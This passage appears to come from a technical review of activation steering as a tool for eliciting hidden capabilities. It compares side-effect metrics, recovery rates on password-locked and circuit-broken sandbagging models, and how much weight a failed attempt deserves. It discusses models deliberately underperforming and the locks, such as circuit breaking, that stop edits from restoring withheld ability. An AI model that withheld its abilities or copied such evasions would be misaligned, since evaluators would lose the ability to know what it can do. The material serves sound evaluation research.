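In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model a system prompt that told it to deflect questions about a mistake it had made, then compared three methods of steering it back towards honesty. The first adds a fixed vector to every token. The other two change a token only if its coordinate along the honesty direction is below a threshold that separates dishonest from honest answers. One of these sets the coordinate to a target value, and the other reflects it to the far side of the threshold.

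For each method, they chose the layer and strength that made the model most honest while keeping at least 90% of the coherence it shows under an honest prompt. At these settings, they then ran MMLU, MT-Bench (which scores conversations), and AlpacaEval (which compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's).

| Honesty steering, Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) | MMLU accuracy |
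|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| Add a fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Set to a target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Reflect across the threshold | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

The three methods differ by only two points in coherence, partly because of the selection rule, but their losses in MMLU accuracy range from 3 to 16 points. A judge's coherence score alone would not have revealed this difference, and neither would a perplexity check. Herbster and colleagues measured the perplexity of the first 50 tokens of each answer under the unsteered model with an honest prompt. The target-setting method scored best on this measure at about the strength where it lost 16 points of MMLU accuracy.

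Herbster and colleagues call MMLU more sensitive than their other two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, but that ranking doesn't include coherence. AlpacaEval scores also collapsed with a different vector. When the researchers added a fixed vector to steer away from toxic language, the judge rated coherence at 90.5 with α = 3. A separate test used the same α but steered three layers later and omitted the abusive system prompt. In that test, the steered model's answers won only 6% of comparisons with the unsteered model's, where 50% would mean no loss. The settings don't match exactly, but such a large gap suggests that a steered model can keep good grammar and structure while becoming far less useful.

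Judges in these studies also rate different things. Izawa and colleagues told theirs to ignore whether the answer was correct, yet a score of 100 required an answer without hallucinations, so successfully steering a model towards the hallucinating persona would count as damage. Herbster and colleagues asked for ratings of fluency, structure, grammar and relevance, while Macocco and colleagues excluded relevance from fluency. None of these instructions would make a judge mark down a well-written solution for an arithmetic error, which may be the most important kind of damage in a capability test.

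A multiple-choice test, or a check on the first 50 tokens, would miss damage that takes several turns to appear. When Herbster and colleagues steered towards compassion by adding a fixed vector in ten-turn conversations, coherence fell as the turns went by. The share of four-word sequences repeated within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the possible explanations have direct evidence. In the Llama-3.3-70B study, the method and the vector both made a large difference. Reflecting tokens lowered accuracy by 3 points, while setting them to a target lowered it by 16. Setting them to a target lowered accuracy by only 4 points when the researchers steered towards compassion. The model mattered too. On Qwen3.6-27B, using the target-setting method to steer towards honesty changed MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points.

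Herbster and colleagues attribute the large loss to the position of the threshold. In Llama, tokens from ordinary exam questions lie below the honesty threshold, so the method treats them as dishonest and moves them a long way, to a target 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. That figure sounds more extreme than it is, because the standard deviation comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do. Qwen doesn't show the loss, which fits this account but doesn't rule out other differences between the models as the cause.

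Differences in which tokens the researchers steered could also explain much of the disagreement, but this is conjecture. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response, so the model processed each exam question without steering. Herbster and colleagues steered every token in their benchmark runs, including the question. Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet and also saw MMLU accuracy fall sharply at high strengths. Steering the prompt clearly has a strong effect on the target. When Herbster and colleagues restricted the target-setting method to the response, the honesty score was 42 instead of 77. They didn't repeat the benchmarks that way. Running MMLU on one model with one vector, first steering every token and then only the response, would settle the question.

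The length of the answer may also matter. A model computes the first token of its response from the activations at the last token of the prompt. If steering starts with the response and the exam answer is a single letter, the vector may have little or no effect on the computation that produces the letter. In a written answer, the disturbance can accumulate over hundreds of tokens. This would explain why MMLU accuracy stayed flat while the text became incoherent. It can't be the full explanation, because the hallucination vector did change MMLU accuracy, so steering must have affected some of the answers.

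The damage MMLU detects depends on how the test is run. The large losses that Sprejer and colleagues found, for instance, came from a version in which the models reasoned step by step before answering. An evaluator learns little from an MMLU check that reads only one answer letter if the planned test requires long written solutions, or from one that steered only the response if the planned test will steer the prompt.

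### Reading only the preferred answer

Forced-choice scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the fixed options and counts the highest as the answer, even if the model would have written something else. Suppose strong steering leaves the next-token probabilities at 0.996 for the start of a slogan, 0.002 for B, 0.001 for A and 0.0005 each for C and D. Forced-choice scoring records B, which has half of the four letters' combined probability. In free text, the model would write B about once in 500 attempts.

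If B is correct, the score shows that information about the answer has survived the disturbance, which is useful evidence that the model has the knowledge. It doesn't show that the steered model can do anything with that knowledge. In one test of a known capability, discussed in the next section, the forced-choice score recovered while the model's text was incoherent. Forced choice can also understate what a model knows. Phi-3 Mini's preference for option C under refusal steering would lower its score even if it still knew the answers.

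### When nothing looks damaged

If no measurement shows damage, steering may simply have had no effect. In the base models that Macocco and colleagues tested, successful steering towards a concept clearly reduced fluency and relevance. In the instruction-tuned versions, steered texts were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones, with nearly perfect fluency and the concept appearing barely more often. Steering also became less effective as the models got larger.

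They conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering, which would matter for capability tests because most models that evaluators care about are instruction-tuned. But the resistance can't be general, since Izawa and colleagues and Herbster and colleagues also steered instruction-tuned models. Herbster and colleagues raised honesty from 24 to 77 in a model five times larger than any in the carrot study. Perhaps a persona or honesty is easier to shift than the topic of an answer, because instruction tuning teaches a model to stay on the given topic. This is a guess, since the studies also used different vectors, layers and strengths.

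The resistance was weaker when Macocco and colleagues steered models away from toxic language. All three steering methods did better than prompting and fine-tuning on that task, but worse when the task was to add a concept. Yang and colleagues found that a plain prompt was competitive with every steering method, but their task was also to add a concept, which limits how far the result generalises. Getting a model to stop holding back may be more like removing a behaviour than adding one, though neither study tested this.

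### One number for everything

Since each measurement has gaps, it is tempting to combine several. The benchmark *AxBench* does this for each answer with a harmonic mean, which Yang and colleagues write as

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Here C is the score for the concept, I the score for relevance to the instruction and F the score for fluency. Each is 0, 1 or 2. If any of them is 0, O is also 0, as with the combined score in the Eiffel Tower sweep.

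| Answer | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Awkward wording | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Concept only hinted at | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Broken text about the concept | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Good text, no concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The rule about zeros prevents a method from earning a respectable score by repeating the concept forever. With an ordinary average, the broken text would get 1.33. Scoring each answer separately also prevents undeserved scores. If half the answers are fluent but lack the concept and the other half have the concept but are broken, no answer is good and the average of O is 0, whereas a harmonic mean of the three averages (1, 2 and 1) would be 1.2.

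An evaluator looking for a capability needs to know why a score is zero, while someone choosing among steering methods can treat both kinds of zero as failures. A zero for a missing concept suggests that steering was too weak or pointed the wrong way, so stronger steering may help, while a zero for broken text suggests that it was already too strong. The evaluator needs the three separate scores to tell whether each strength is below or above the usable range.

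### Throwing away broken answers

Steering doesn't make answers incoherent at random. An evaluator who drops the incoherent answers because they don't show what the model knows is therefore computing accuracy on a biased sample.

Scoring only the coherent answers can make a steered model look more accurate than it is. For example, a test might have 50 short questions and 50 long ones. Suppose the steered model gives coherent answers to 45 of the short questions, 36 of them correct, and to only 10 of the long questions, 2 of them correct. Its accuracy is 69% (38 of 55) on the coherent answers, most of which are to short questions, but 38% on the full set.

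Discarding broken answers can also hide a capability. The right steering strength varies from question to question, as the Eiffel Tower trials showed, so the answers that break may be the ones where steering had the most effect. Suppose a locked model scores 20% without steering. At some strength, steering strongly affects the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and makes all 40 incoherent. It does almost nothing on the other 60, where the model still underperforms and gets 12 right. After the evaluator discards the broken answers, accuracy is 12 out of 60, still 20%. The evaluator sees coherent text and no improvement, which looks like good evidence that the model has no hidden capability.

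Counting broken answers as wrong avoids this selection but doesn't separate damage from inability. It gives an accuracy of 12%. It is more honest to report both limits on the accuracy the model would have had if none of its answers had broken. With n questions, c correct answers and b broken ones, these limits are c/n and (c + b)/n, assuming that the coherent answers would have stayed the same. In this example they are 12% and 52%, so the test does not rule out a large hidden ability.

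Herbster and colleagues used a 90% rule to discard whole settings instead of single answers. This keeps the set of questions intact, but like any cap on steering strength, it may rule out the only settings at which a locked model would respond.

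## Has steering missed capabilities known to be present?

Steering has missed capabilities that were certainly present, sometimes because of a detail of the method. Most of the evidence comes from locked models. In one study, steering recovered nearly all of a locked capability in eleven models, but variants of the same edit often recovered much less, and sometimes nothing.

### How a known-positive test works

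A known-positive test uses a model that certainly has the capability, so a failure to bring it out must be the method's fault. Locked models serve this purpose. The lock can be an instruction in the prompt to answer wrongly. It can also come from further training, after which the model answers well only when it sees a password, or badly only when the prompt looks like an evaluation. Since the researchers hold the key, they can measure accuracy with the lock on and off. They then leave the lock on and check how much of the lost accuracy an elicitation method restores:

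recovery = (steered accuracy − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 90% when unlocked and 50% when steered, the recovery is 40/80, or 50%. Recovery can exceed 100% if the steered model does better than the unlocked one.

Many locked models score far below chance. In one 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on four-option questions was 98 points lower when locked than when unlocked, so the locked model scored at most 2%, while guessing would give 25%. It must still be identifying the correct answer to avoid it so reliably. If a model scores 2% locked and 92% unlocked, an edit that only made it guess would raise its score to 25%, closing 26% of the gap. A recovery of about a quarter is therefore weak evidence that the capability has come back.

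### Eleven models and one edit

Le and colleagues report that additive steering failed to bring out hidden capabilities in a 2025 benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, although fine-tuning succeeded. They suspected that the failure came from how and where the steering was applied, and tested a different operation on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

They ran each model on about 40 questions, locked and unlocked, and used the difference between the two mean activations as the steering vector. Then, with the lock on, they set the coordinate along this vector to its average unlocked value at every token position in five layers. They chose the five layers one at a time, each time adding the layer that brought the locked model's answer probabilities closest to those of the unlocked model. They measured recovery on school science questions not used to build the vector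 or choose the layers.

The table shows the average recovery for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Set to the unlocked value | Set to zero | Random direction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 34% | 0% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 101% | 77% | 0% | 101% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 68% | 0% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 101% | 0% | 100% |

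Across all eleven models, setting the coordinate to the unlocked value recovered 94 to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. Setting it to zero recovered from 6 to 101%. A random direction recovered at most 1%, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to unlock the capability.

Zeroing also gave very different results across repeats of the experiment on the same model. In Qwen2.5-14B it recovered 61% on average, with a standard deviation of 43 points. Setting the coordinate to the unlocked value was far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 5 points or less in every model. For zeroing in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports a recovery of 26% in its text but 34% in its table.

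With the layers already chosen, a vector computed from two pairs of locked and unlocked examples recovered 97% of the gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and one computed from five pairs recovered all of it.

### The threshold

Zeroing moves the activation in the right direction but may not move it far enough. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average coordinate along the steering vector was −28 with the lock on and +68 with it off, a distance of 96. Le and colleagues moved the coordinate in steps from the locked value to the unlocked one and measured accuracy at each step. Accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply around a point 61% of the way along:

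−28 + 0.61 × 96 ≈ +31

Most of the rise took place within about a third of the total distance, or 31 units.

| Push from the locked value | New coordinate | Share of the distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28 | 0% | locked level |
| 28 (zeroing) | 0 | 29% | still low |
| 59 | +31 | 61% | about halfway up |
| 96 | +68 | 100% | unlocked level |

An evaluator who pushed this model by 28 units, in the right direction and at the right layers, would still see almost no change. They might conclude that the capability was absent, when a push about twice as large would have started to reveal it. In models whose unlocked average is close to zero, zeroing moves the coordinate past the threshold and works well. An evaluator can't know in advance which case applies. Le and colleagues found that the size of the unlocked coordinate only weakly predicted whether zeroing would fail.

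They also think the threshold explains why additive steering failed in the 2025 benchmark, because the addition never brought the activation to the unlocked value. This is plausible, but their eleven-model comparison did not include addition. Adding the whole difference of means with α = 1 would move the average locked activation to the average unlocked one, so at a single layer a large enough addition should cross the threshold too.

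Adding and setting differ more when the evaluator edits several layers. Setting the coordinate again at a later layer keeps it at the target, while each further addition can push it past that value. Addition at five layers could therefore be too weak at a low α and cause damage at a slightly higher one, but none of these studies measured this.

### The wrong layers, or too many

Le and colleagues kept the steering vectors fixed and changed only the layers where they applied them, to separate the effect of layer choice from the effect of direction.

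| Locked model | Five layers from the search | Five random layers | All layers in the range (about 23) | Five worst layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, password | 97% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, password | 100% | 74% | 45% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, password | 99% | 82% | 95% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompt | 80% | 35% | 53% | −1% |

Editing the wrong layers could miss the capability completely. Editing every layer didn't solve this problem in Llama-3-8B, where it recovered less than half of the gap, probably because so many edits distorted the rest of the computation.

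*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, a companion paper by the same researchers (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), offers an explanation. It proposes that early layers detect the condition for underperforming and write a signal along one direction of the residual stream, which a later layer uses to determine the answer. If an evaluator corrects the signal too early, the next layers write it again. Once the answer has been determined, correcting the signal is too late. A single edit should therefore work only at layers after the signal is last written and before the answer is determined.

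They tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with locks made by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired answers. One edit at a well-chosen layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96%. The layer that wrote most strongly along the direction predicted well which layer was best to edit (correlation 0.84).

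The theory predicts the exact range of layers less well. In one Llama-3-8B run, the writing peaked at layer 15 and the answer began to settle near layer 22, but the edit worked from layer 11 to layer 19.

Editing more layers helped some models and harmed others. In 11 of the 33 runs, editing every layer in the range recovered less than editing the single best layer, and in two Qwen runs recovery fell from about 100% to 44% and 57%. But in another Qwen model, which was still writing the signal when its answer began to form, the best single edit recovered 44%, five edits recovered 76%, and editing the whole range recovered 95%. An evaluator who edited only the best layer, or only the whole range, would have missed much of the capability in some of these runs.

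### A direction from the wrong cause

A model can underperform because it was prompted to or because of its training. Le and colleagues found that these causes affect the model's activations differently. In all four models they compared, the steering vectors for prompted and fine-tuned underperformance were almost at right angles. A vector from prompted underperformance recovered about 0% of the performance gap in a model locked by fine-tuning, while vectors from the matching cause recovered 96 to 104%. Vectors from reinforcement learning were also nearly at right angles to those from fine-tuning.

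An evaluator could easily make this mistake by telling a model suspected of underperforming to answer wrongly, subtracting the resulting activations from its normal ones, and steering along the difference. If the model underperforms because of its training, this vector would probably have no effect, however carefully the evaluator chose the steering strength.

The subject of the questions mattered much less than why the model failed them. A vector computed from school science questions also recovered locked knowledge about hazardous biology, as measured by the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. The vector therefore seems to represent the withholding of an answer rather than the answer's content. Evaluators could build a vector on a harmless subject and apply it to a dangerous one. Vectors worked less well across separately trained models, where they recovered 48 to 76%.

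A vector from the right cause can fail too. *Activation Flow*, a follow-up by the same group, describes two password-locked models in which the usual difference-of-means vector brought accuracy to at most 3% at any layer. The researchers then used 40 questions with known answers to find a single shift that, when added to the activations for every question, moved the model's preferences towards the correct options. They kept only the five directions that most influenced those preferences, because a shift that fitted every question exactly did worse on new ones. Setting the activations' coordinate along the resulting vector raised accuracy on new questions to 72% in one model and 82% in the other.

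The successful vector was nearly at right angles to the one that failed, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.05. The knowledge was present, but the standard way of building a steering vector missed it at every layer.

Since the new vector came from correct answers, it could have taught the model something. With a single labelled question, it did teach a preference for one letter. One locked model, when steered, answered 65 of 100 new questions with the letter that had been correct in the example. But such a preference can't produce much more than 25% accuracy on a balanced test, so it doesn't explain scores of 72% and 82%.

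### A lock that no fixed edit opened

The misses described so far could all be fixed by steering differently. Le and colleagues also tested circuit-broken models, which had been trained further so that their internal activations were scrambled whenever the password was missing. The capability was still intact, since accuracy with the password stayed within 4 points of the original model's. But setting the coordinate recovered −11%, compared with 99% before the scrambling, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%.

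The researchers then tried edits that transform the whole activation instead of one coordinate. One of these reproduced the unlocked coordinate almost exactly but still recovered nothing. They attribute this to many layers taking part in the scrambling each time the model runs, so that later layers undo whatever an edit repairs earlier on. Tan and colleagues likewise found that none of 15 circuit-broken models responded to an edit at any single layer.

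Circuit-broken models from the 2025 benchmark at first appeared easier to unlock. Forced-choice scoring, which ignores whether the model can write a sensible answer, showed 89% recovery. When the models wrote freely, their text was often incoherent, and only 35% of the gap was recovered in coherent answers.

Tan and colleagues did open such locks completely with a different intervention. They saved what the model's attention heads store when it reads the password, and inserted it while the model answered questions without the password. They prove that doing this with the full password gives the same answers as putting the password in the prompt. A slightly wrong password worked just as well. These results confirm that the capability was present, but the method would hardly help an evaluator who has no idea what the password looks like.

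### Harder tasks

Most of these results concern multiple-choice questions. When Le and colleagues locked models' ability to write short programs, setting the coordinate recovered 92 to 105% of the gap in three models specialised for code, but only 39% in Qwen3-4B, a general model.

That model also lost fluency. Steering recovered 39% of the 44-point gap, or about 17 points. The same edit lowered the model's score by 22 points when the password was present, so it harmed the unlocked ability more than it helped the locked one. The steering may therefore have released more of the capability than the score shows while also damaging part of it.

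The code locks were also fairly easy to open. Zeroing alone recovered more than 90% in two of the specialised models. Le and colleagues don't claim their method would work on a harder lock.

Withheld ability may be harder to restore when a model gives long answers. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model underperform while writing freely instead of choosing a letter. In three of the four usable runs, no edit that preserved fluency restored the ability. Le and colleagues think the signal to underperform was spread over many tokens, so no single position carried enough of it.

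### How far the locked-model results reach

The main study is a preprint, and two of the papers discussed with it come from the same small group. The locks are artificial, and nobody knows whether a model that began underperforming on its own would have one stable direction that an edit could reverse.

The tests also gave the evaluator unusually good information. Le and colleagues took both the vector and the target value from the unlocked model, and used its answers to choose the layers. In a real evaluation, anyone with such data would already know the model had the capability. A vector they built without the password, from correct answers to science questions, recovered only about 28% of the locked hazardous knowledge in Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Activation Flow* did much better on science questions, raising average accuracy in six locked models from 5% to 85% with 40 labelled examples. The unlocked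 models averaged 92%. But the method needs correct answers, which evaluators may not have for a capability beyond their own expertise.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), at Dartmouth College, provide some independent evidence using a different way of editing models. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, they told four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to underperform on MMLU. They measured which attention heads tended to vary together from question to question, and compared these patterns with those in the same models when they were trying to answer correctly. Then they switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their group of heads.

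This recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads, even when the random heads came from the same layers. The gain varied between models. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points. However, the models underperformed because of an instruction, and the edit may have worked by making them worse at reading or following it. Unlocking a model that was locked by fine-tuning is stronger evidence, because there is no instruction to disrupt.

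### Roles that a prompt brings out and steering doesn't

A model without a lock can also serve as a known positive. If a plain prompt brings out an ability, the ability is there, and researchers can check whether steering brings it out too. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) made this comparison for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt told the model who to be. For steering, they added a difference-of-means vector at layer 15. A judge model scored how well each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

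| Type of behaviour | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering matched prompting for traits and tendencies but did much worse for roles that depend on knowledge. A one-line prompt was enough to get the model to play Marie Curie, so the necessary knowledge was present. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but can't supply facts that the context hasn't already activated.

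The damage from steering could also explain part of the difference. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. A model that rambles will probably do worse at a role that needs accurate biographical facts than at being extraverted. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that coherence approached zero at the highest strengths, so the averages may include answers from well beyond the usable range. They also steered only one layer, and the results from locked models show how much that choice can matter.

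These results differ from those of Le and colleagues, whose steered models answered science questions correctly, but the vector had a different role in each task. In the locked models, the question indicates which knowledge is needed, and the vector only has to stop the model from withholding it. The public-figure prompts don't indicate who the model should be, so a Marie Curie vector has to supply that identity. Capability tests usually resemble the locked-model case, so the poor results for public figures probably understate how well steering would work in such a test.

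### When steering raised ability

Researchers have also used steering to raise scores, mostly in mathematics, in models that had never been locked. The simplest approach is to train the steering vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to find a vector that led to more correct answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one vector at the last layer closed over half the gap between the original model and a fully trained one.

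Much of this gain came from one word. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". When Sinii and colleagues started the answer with "To" and didn't steer, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Steering had found a real improvement, but a better prompt could have found one too. Vectors at earlier layers worked differently, and many raised accuracy further.

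Steering vectors trained for one model don't always work on a related one. Vectors trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at mathematics, although the two models have the same size and number of layers. Vectors trained for the Instruct model did improve its mathematics.

Other studies have tested whether steering can make a base model reason like a "thinking" model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tried to induce backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. A vector computed from the base model's own activations reliably caused backtracking in the thinking model, but not in the base model. The base model therefore had a suitable direction but did not use it to backtrack. This negative result may have been correct, because the base model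 may have been unable to use the direction that way.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, had more success. They sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a vector for each type in the base model. Both models then predicted each token of an answer. The researchers steered the base model only when the predictions differed, using the thinking model's activations to choose the vector.

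Steering base models on only about 5 to 12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap between them and four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, measured on three mathematics benchmarks. Random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy below the unsteered level in both model pairs tested, so the gain depended on the vectors' directions.

The base model had help from the thinking model, which ran beside it and showed when to steer by indicating where the base model was about to diverge. Steering at random positions instead eliminated the whole gain in the smaller of the two model pairs and most of it in the larger. An evaluator who suspects a hidden ability will rarely have a second model that already shows it and can supply this timing.

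For thinking models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the same method closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues infer that imitation teaches abilities the base model lacks, but they acknowledge that their vectors may have been worse in these cases. The choice of vectors and timing made a large difference for the base model Qwen2.5-32B. It scored about 69% on school mathematics without steering, 95.5% with vectors and timing derived from a thinking model trained by reinforcement learning, and only 78.4% with those derived from a model trained by imitation. An evaluator who had tried only the imitation-derived vectors and timing would have missed 17 points of the accuracy that steering could bring out of the same model.

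## How much should a failed attempt lower belief in the capability?

A failed attempt can lower the probability that the model has the capability, but it can't show that the capability is absent, because steering can fail to elicit a capability the model has. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the change. The size depends mainly on the miss rate, which is how often steering fails when the capability is present.

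### The calculation

Let p be the evaluator's probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let m be the miss rate. Assume for now that there are no false positives, meaning that a model without the capability always fails. A failure then happens either because the model has the capability and the test misses it (probability pm) or because the model lacks it (probability 1 − p). After a failure, the probability that the model has the capability is therefore

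P(capability | failure) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If the prior probability of the capability is p = 0.5, a failed attempt lowers it to 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 when the miss rate is 0.8, and to 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.09 when the miss rate is 0.1. The table includes two other priors.

| Miss rate | Belief after failure, from 0.9 | From 0.5 | From 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
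| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

When the miss rate is high, a failed attempt lowers the evaluator's belief in the capability only slightly. Even if the test always misses, a failure leaves that belief unchanged and doesn't raise it. The side effects of steering can therefore be a reason not to rule out a hidden capability, but they aren't evidence that the model has one.

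The LessWrong post *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* derives a similar result without ruling out false positives, using a suspect's failure to confess as its example. Let d be the probability of detecting a capability that is present, so d = 1 − m, and suppose that a success is r times as likely with the capability as without it. A failure then favours absence by a factor of

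(1 − d/r) / (1 − d)

With r = 10, this factor is 9.1 for d = 0.9, 1.18 for d = 0.17 and 1.02 for d = 0.02. As d approaches zero, the factor approaches 1, so a failure barely lowers belief in the capability, however convincing a success would have been.

Elliott Sober holds that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally, and should mean that absence of evidence is typically not much evidence of absence. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) suggests instead that it is typically not *objective* evidence, because the probabilities involved lack an objective basis. Both points apply to steering. A failure is weak evidence if the miss rate is high, and if nobody has measured the miss rate, the strength of the evidence is partly a matter of opinion. An evaluator who thinks miss rates of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely should use the average,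 0.5, for a single attempt. A failure then lowers belief in the capability from 0.50 to 0.33, but a colleague with a different guess about the miss rate will get a different answer.

### Four chances to miss

An evaluator can estimate an unmeasured miss rate by breaking the attempt into stages that must all succeed. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| What has to go right | Probability | Running product |
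|---|---|---|
| The steering vector points in a suitable direction | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| A usable range exists for that vector | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| The sweep includes a strength inside the range | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| The ability survives the side effects and the scoring registers it | 0.8 | 0.17 |

The chance of detecting the capability is 0.17, so the miss rate is 0.83 and a failure lowers belief only from 0.50 to 0.45, even though each stage has at least a 0.5 chance of success. Fixing one stage helps little. For example, a perfect sweep would raise the detection rate to 0.24, and a failure would then lower belief to 0.43. Lowering belief to 0.09 would require a detection rate of 0.9, or a success rate of about 0.97 at each of the four stages.

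Multiplying the numbers is correct only if each one is the probability of success given that the earlier stages succeeded. If the evaluator estimates each stage separately, the product assumes that the stages are independent, which they may not be. For example, a poor direction can also shrink or remove the usable range of steering strengths. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares vectors built from different selections of examples. Most produced the target behaviour at least 97% of the time at α = 6, with little or no degenerate text. One weaker vector reached only 79% at that strength and needed α = 8 to reach 99%, where 37% of the text was degenerate.

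This kind of dependence makes the simple product too pessimistic. Suppose a usable range exists for 75% of suitable vectors and 12.5% of unsuitable ones. The overall figure is still 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, but the correct factor for the second stage is 0.75, which raises the probability of detection from 0.17 to 0.25. Dependence can also make the product too optimistic. If the capability appears only under strong steering, the strengths that elicit it may be the ones most likely to ruin the answer, so the factor for the last stage should be below 0.8.

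Some behaviours may have no usable range. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which some behaviours could not be steered at all. Even vectors that worked on average sometimes had no effect on individual inputs, or had the opposite of the intended effect.

### Ten failures with one vector

Repeating a weak test can make up for its weakness if the attempts are independent. With ten independent attempts, each with a miss rate of 0.83, the chance of missing a real capability every time would be 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16, and ten failures would lower belief from 0.50 to about 0.14.

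Ten sweeps with the same vector don't provide that much evidence, because they share its faults. In the invented example, there is a 70% chance that the vector points the wrong way or has no usable range. Repeating the sweep can't fix either problem, so the miss rate stays at or above 0.70 and belief in the capability can't fall below 0.41, however many sweeps fail.

New questions and finer steps in α are useful up to that limit. Beyond it, the evaluator needs an attempt that could succeed where earlier ones failed. In the two locked models where *Activation Flow* found a working direction, the usual vector had failed at every layer, and dozens of those failures gave little more evidence against the capability than one. The operation matters as well as the vector. Le and colleagues set the coordinate instead of adding a vector, and recovered 99% of the gap in one of the models that had resisted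 steering in *The Elicitation Game*.

How an attempt fails may hint at which stage went wrong. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures into four types according to the model's activations. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90% of failures across three families of test cases, the activation had a negative coordinate along the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a lack of knowledge, meaning that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. In another 10 to 27% of failures, the activations were highly sensitive to disturbance, and steering had almost no effect on the answer.

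If that interpretation is right, a failure of the sensitive type provides little evidence about the capability, while a negative coordinate is some evidence against it. But the interpretation is unreliable for a model that might be withholding answers, because the locked Qwen2.5-1.5B also had a negative average coordinate even though it had the knowledge. The types also overlap. The paper's measure of group separation, on which 1 would be a clean separation, was between 0.32 and 0.59.

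### Why a success counts for more

If a test had no false positives, a single success would prove that the model has the capability, even if the test missed most capabilities. Real tests have some, so a success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by d/f, where d is the detection rate and f is the probability that a model without the capability passes anyway. With d = 0.17 and f = 0.01, a success raises belief from 0.50 to 0.94, while a failure lowers it only to 0.46. With f = 0.10, a success raises belief only to 0.63.

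The false-positive rate depends heavily on how the evaluator made the vector. The difference in mean activations between honest and dishonest answers contains almost no information about chemistry, so if steering with it suddenly improves chemistry answers, that is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. Improvement from a vector fitted to correct answers is weaker evidence because the vector may supply the capability being tested, as the trained networks in the logic study by Maraia and colleagues may have done.

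Steering can also raise a score just by changing which answers the model prefers. Suppose C is correct for 40% of the questions in a four-option test, and a locked model scores 20%. A vector that makes the model always choose C doubles the score without unlocking any knowledge. A test in which each option is correct equally often largely prevents this.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin give an example of an empty success. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies "57", which is correct but is no evidence that it can add. Changing 34 to 35 would reveal this, because the model would still answer 57. Evaluators can check steering in a similar way by fixing the vector and then changing the questions.

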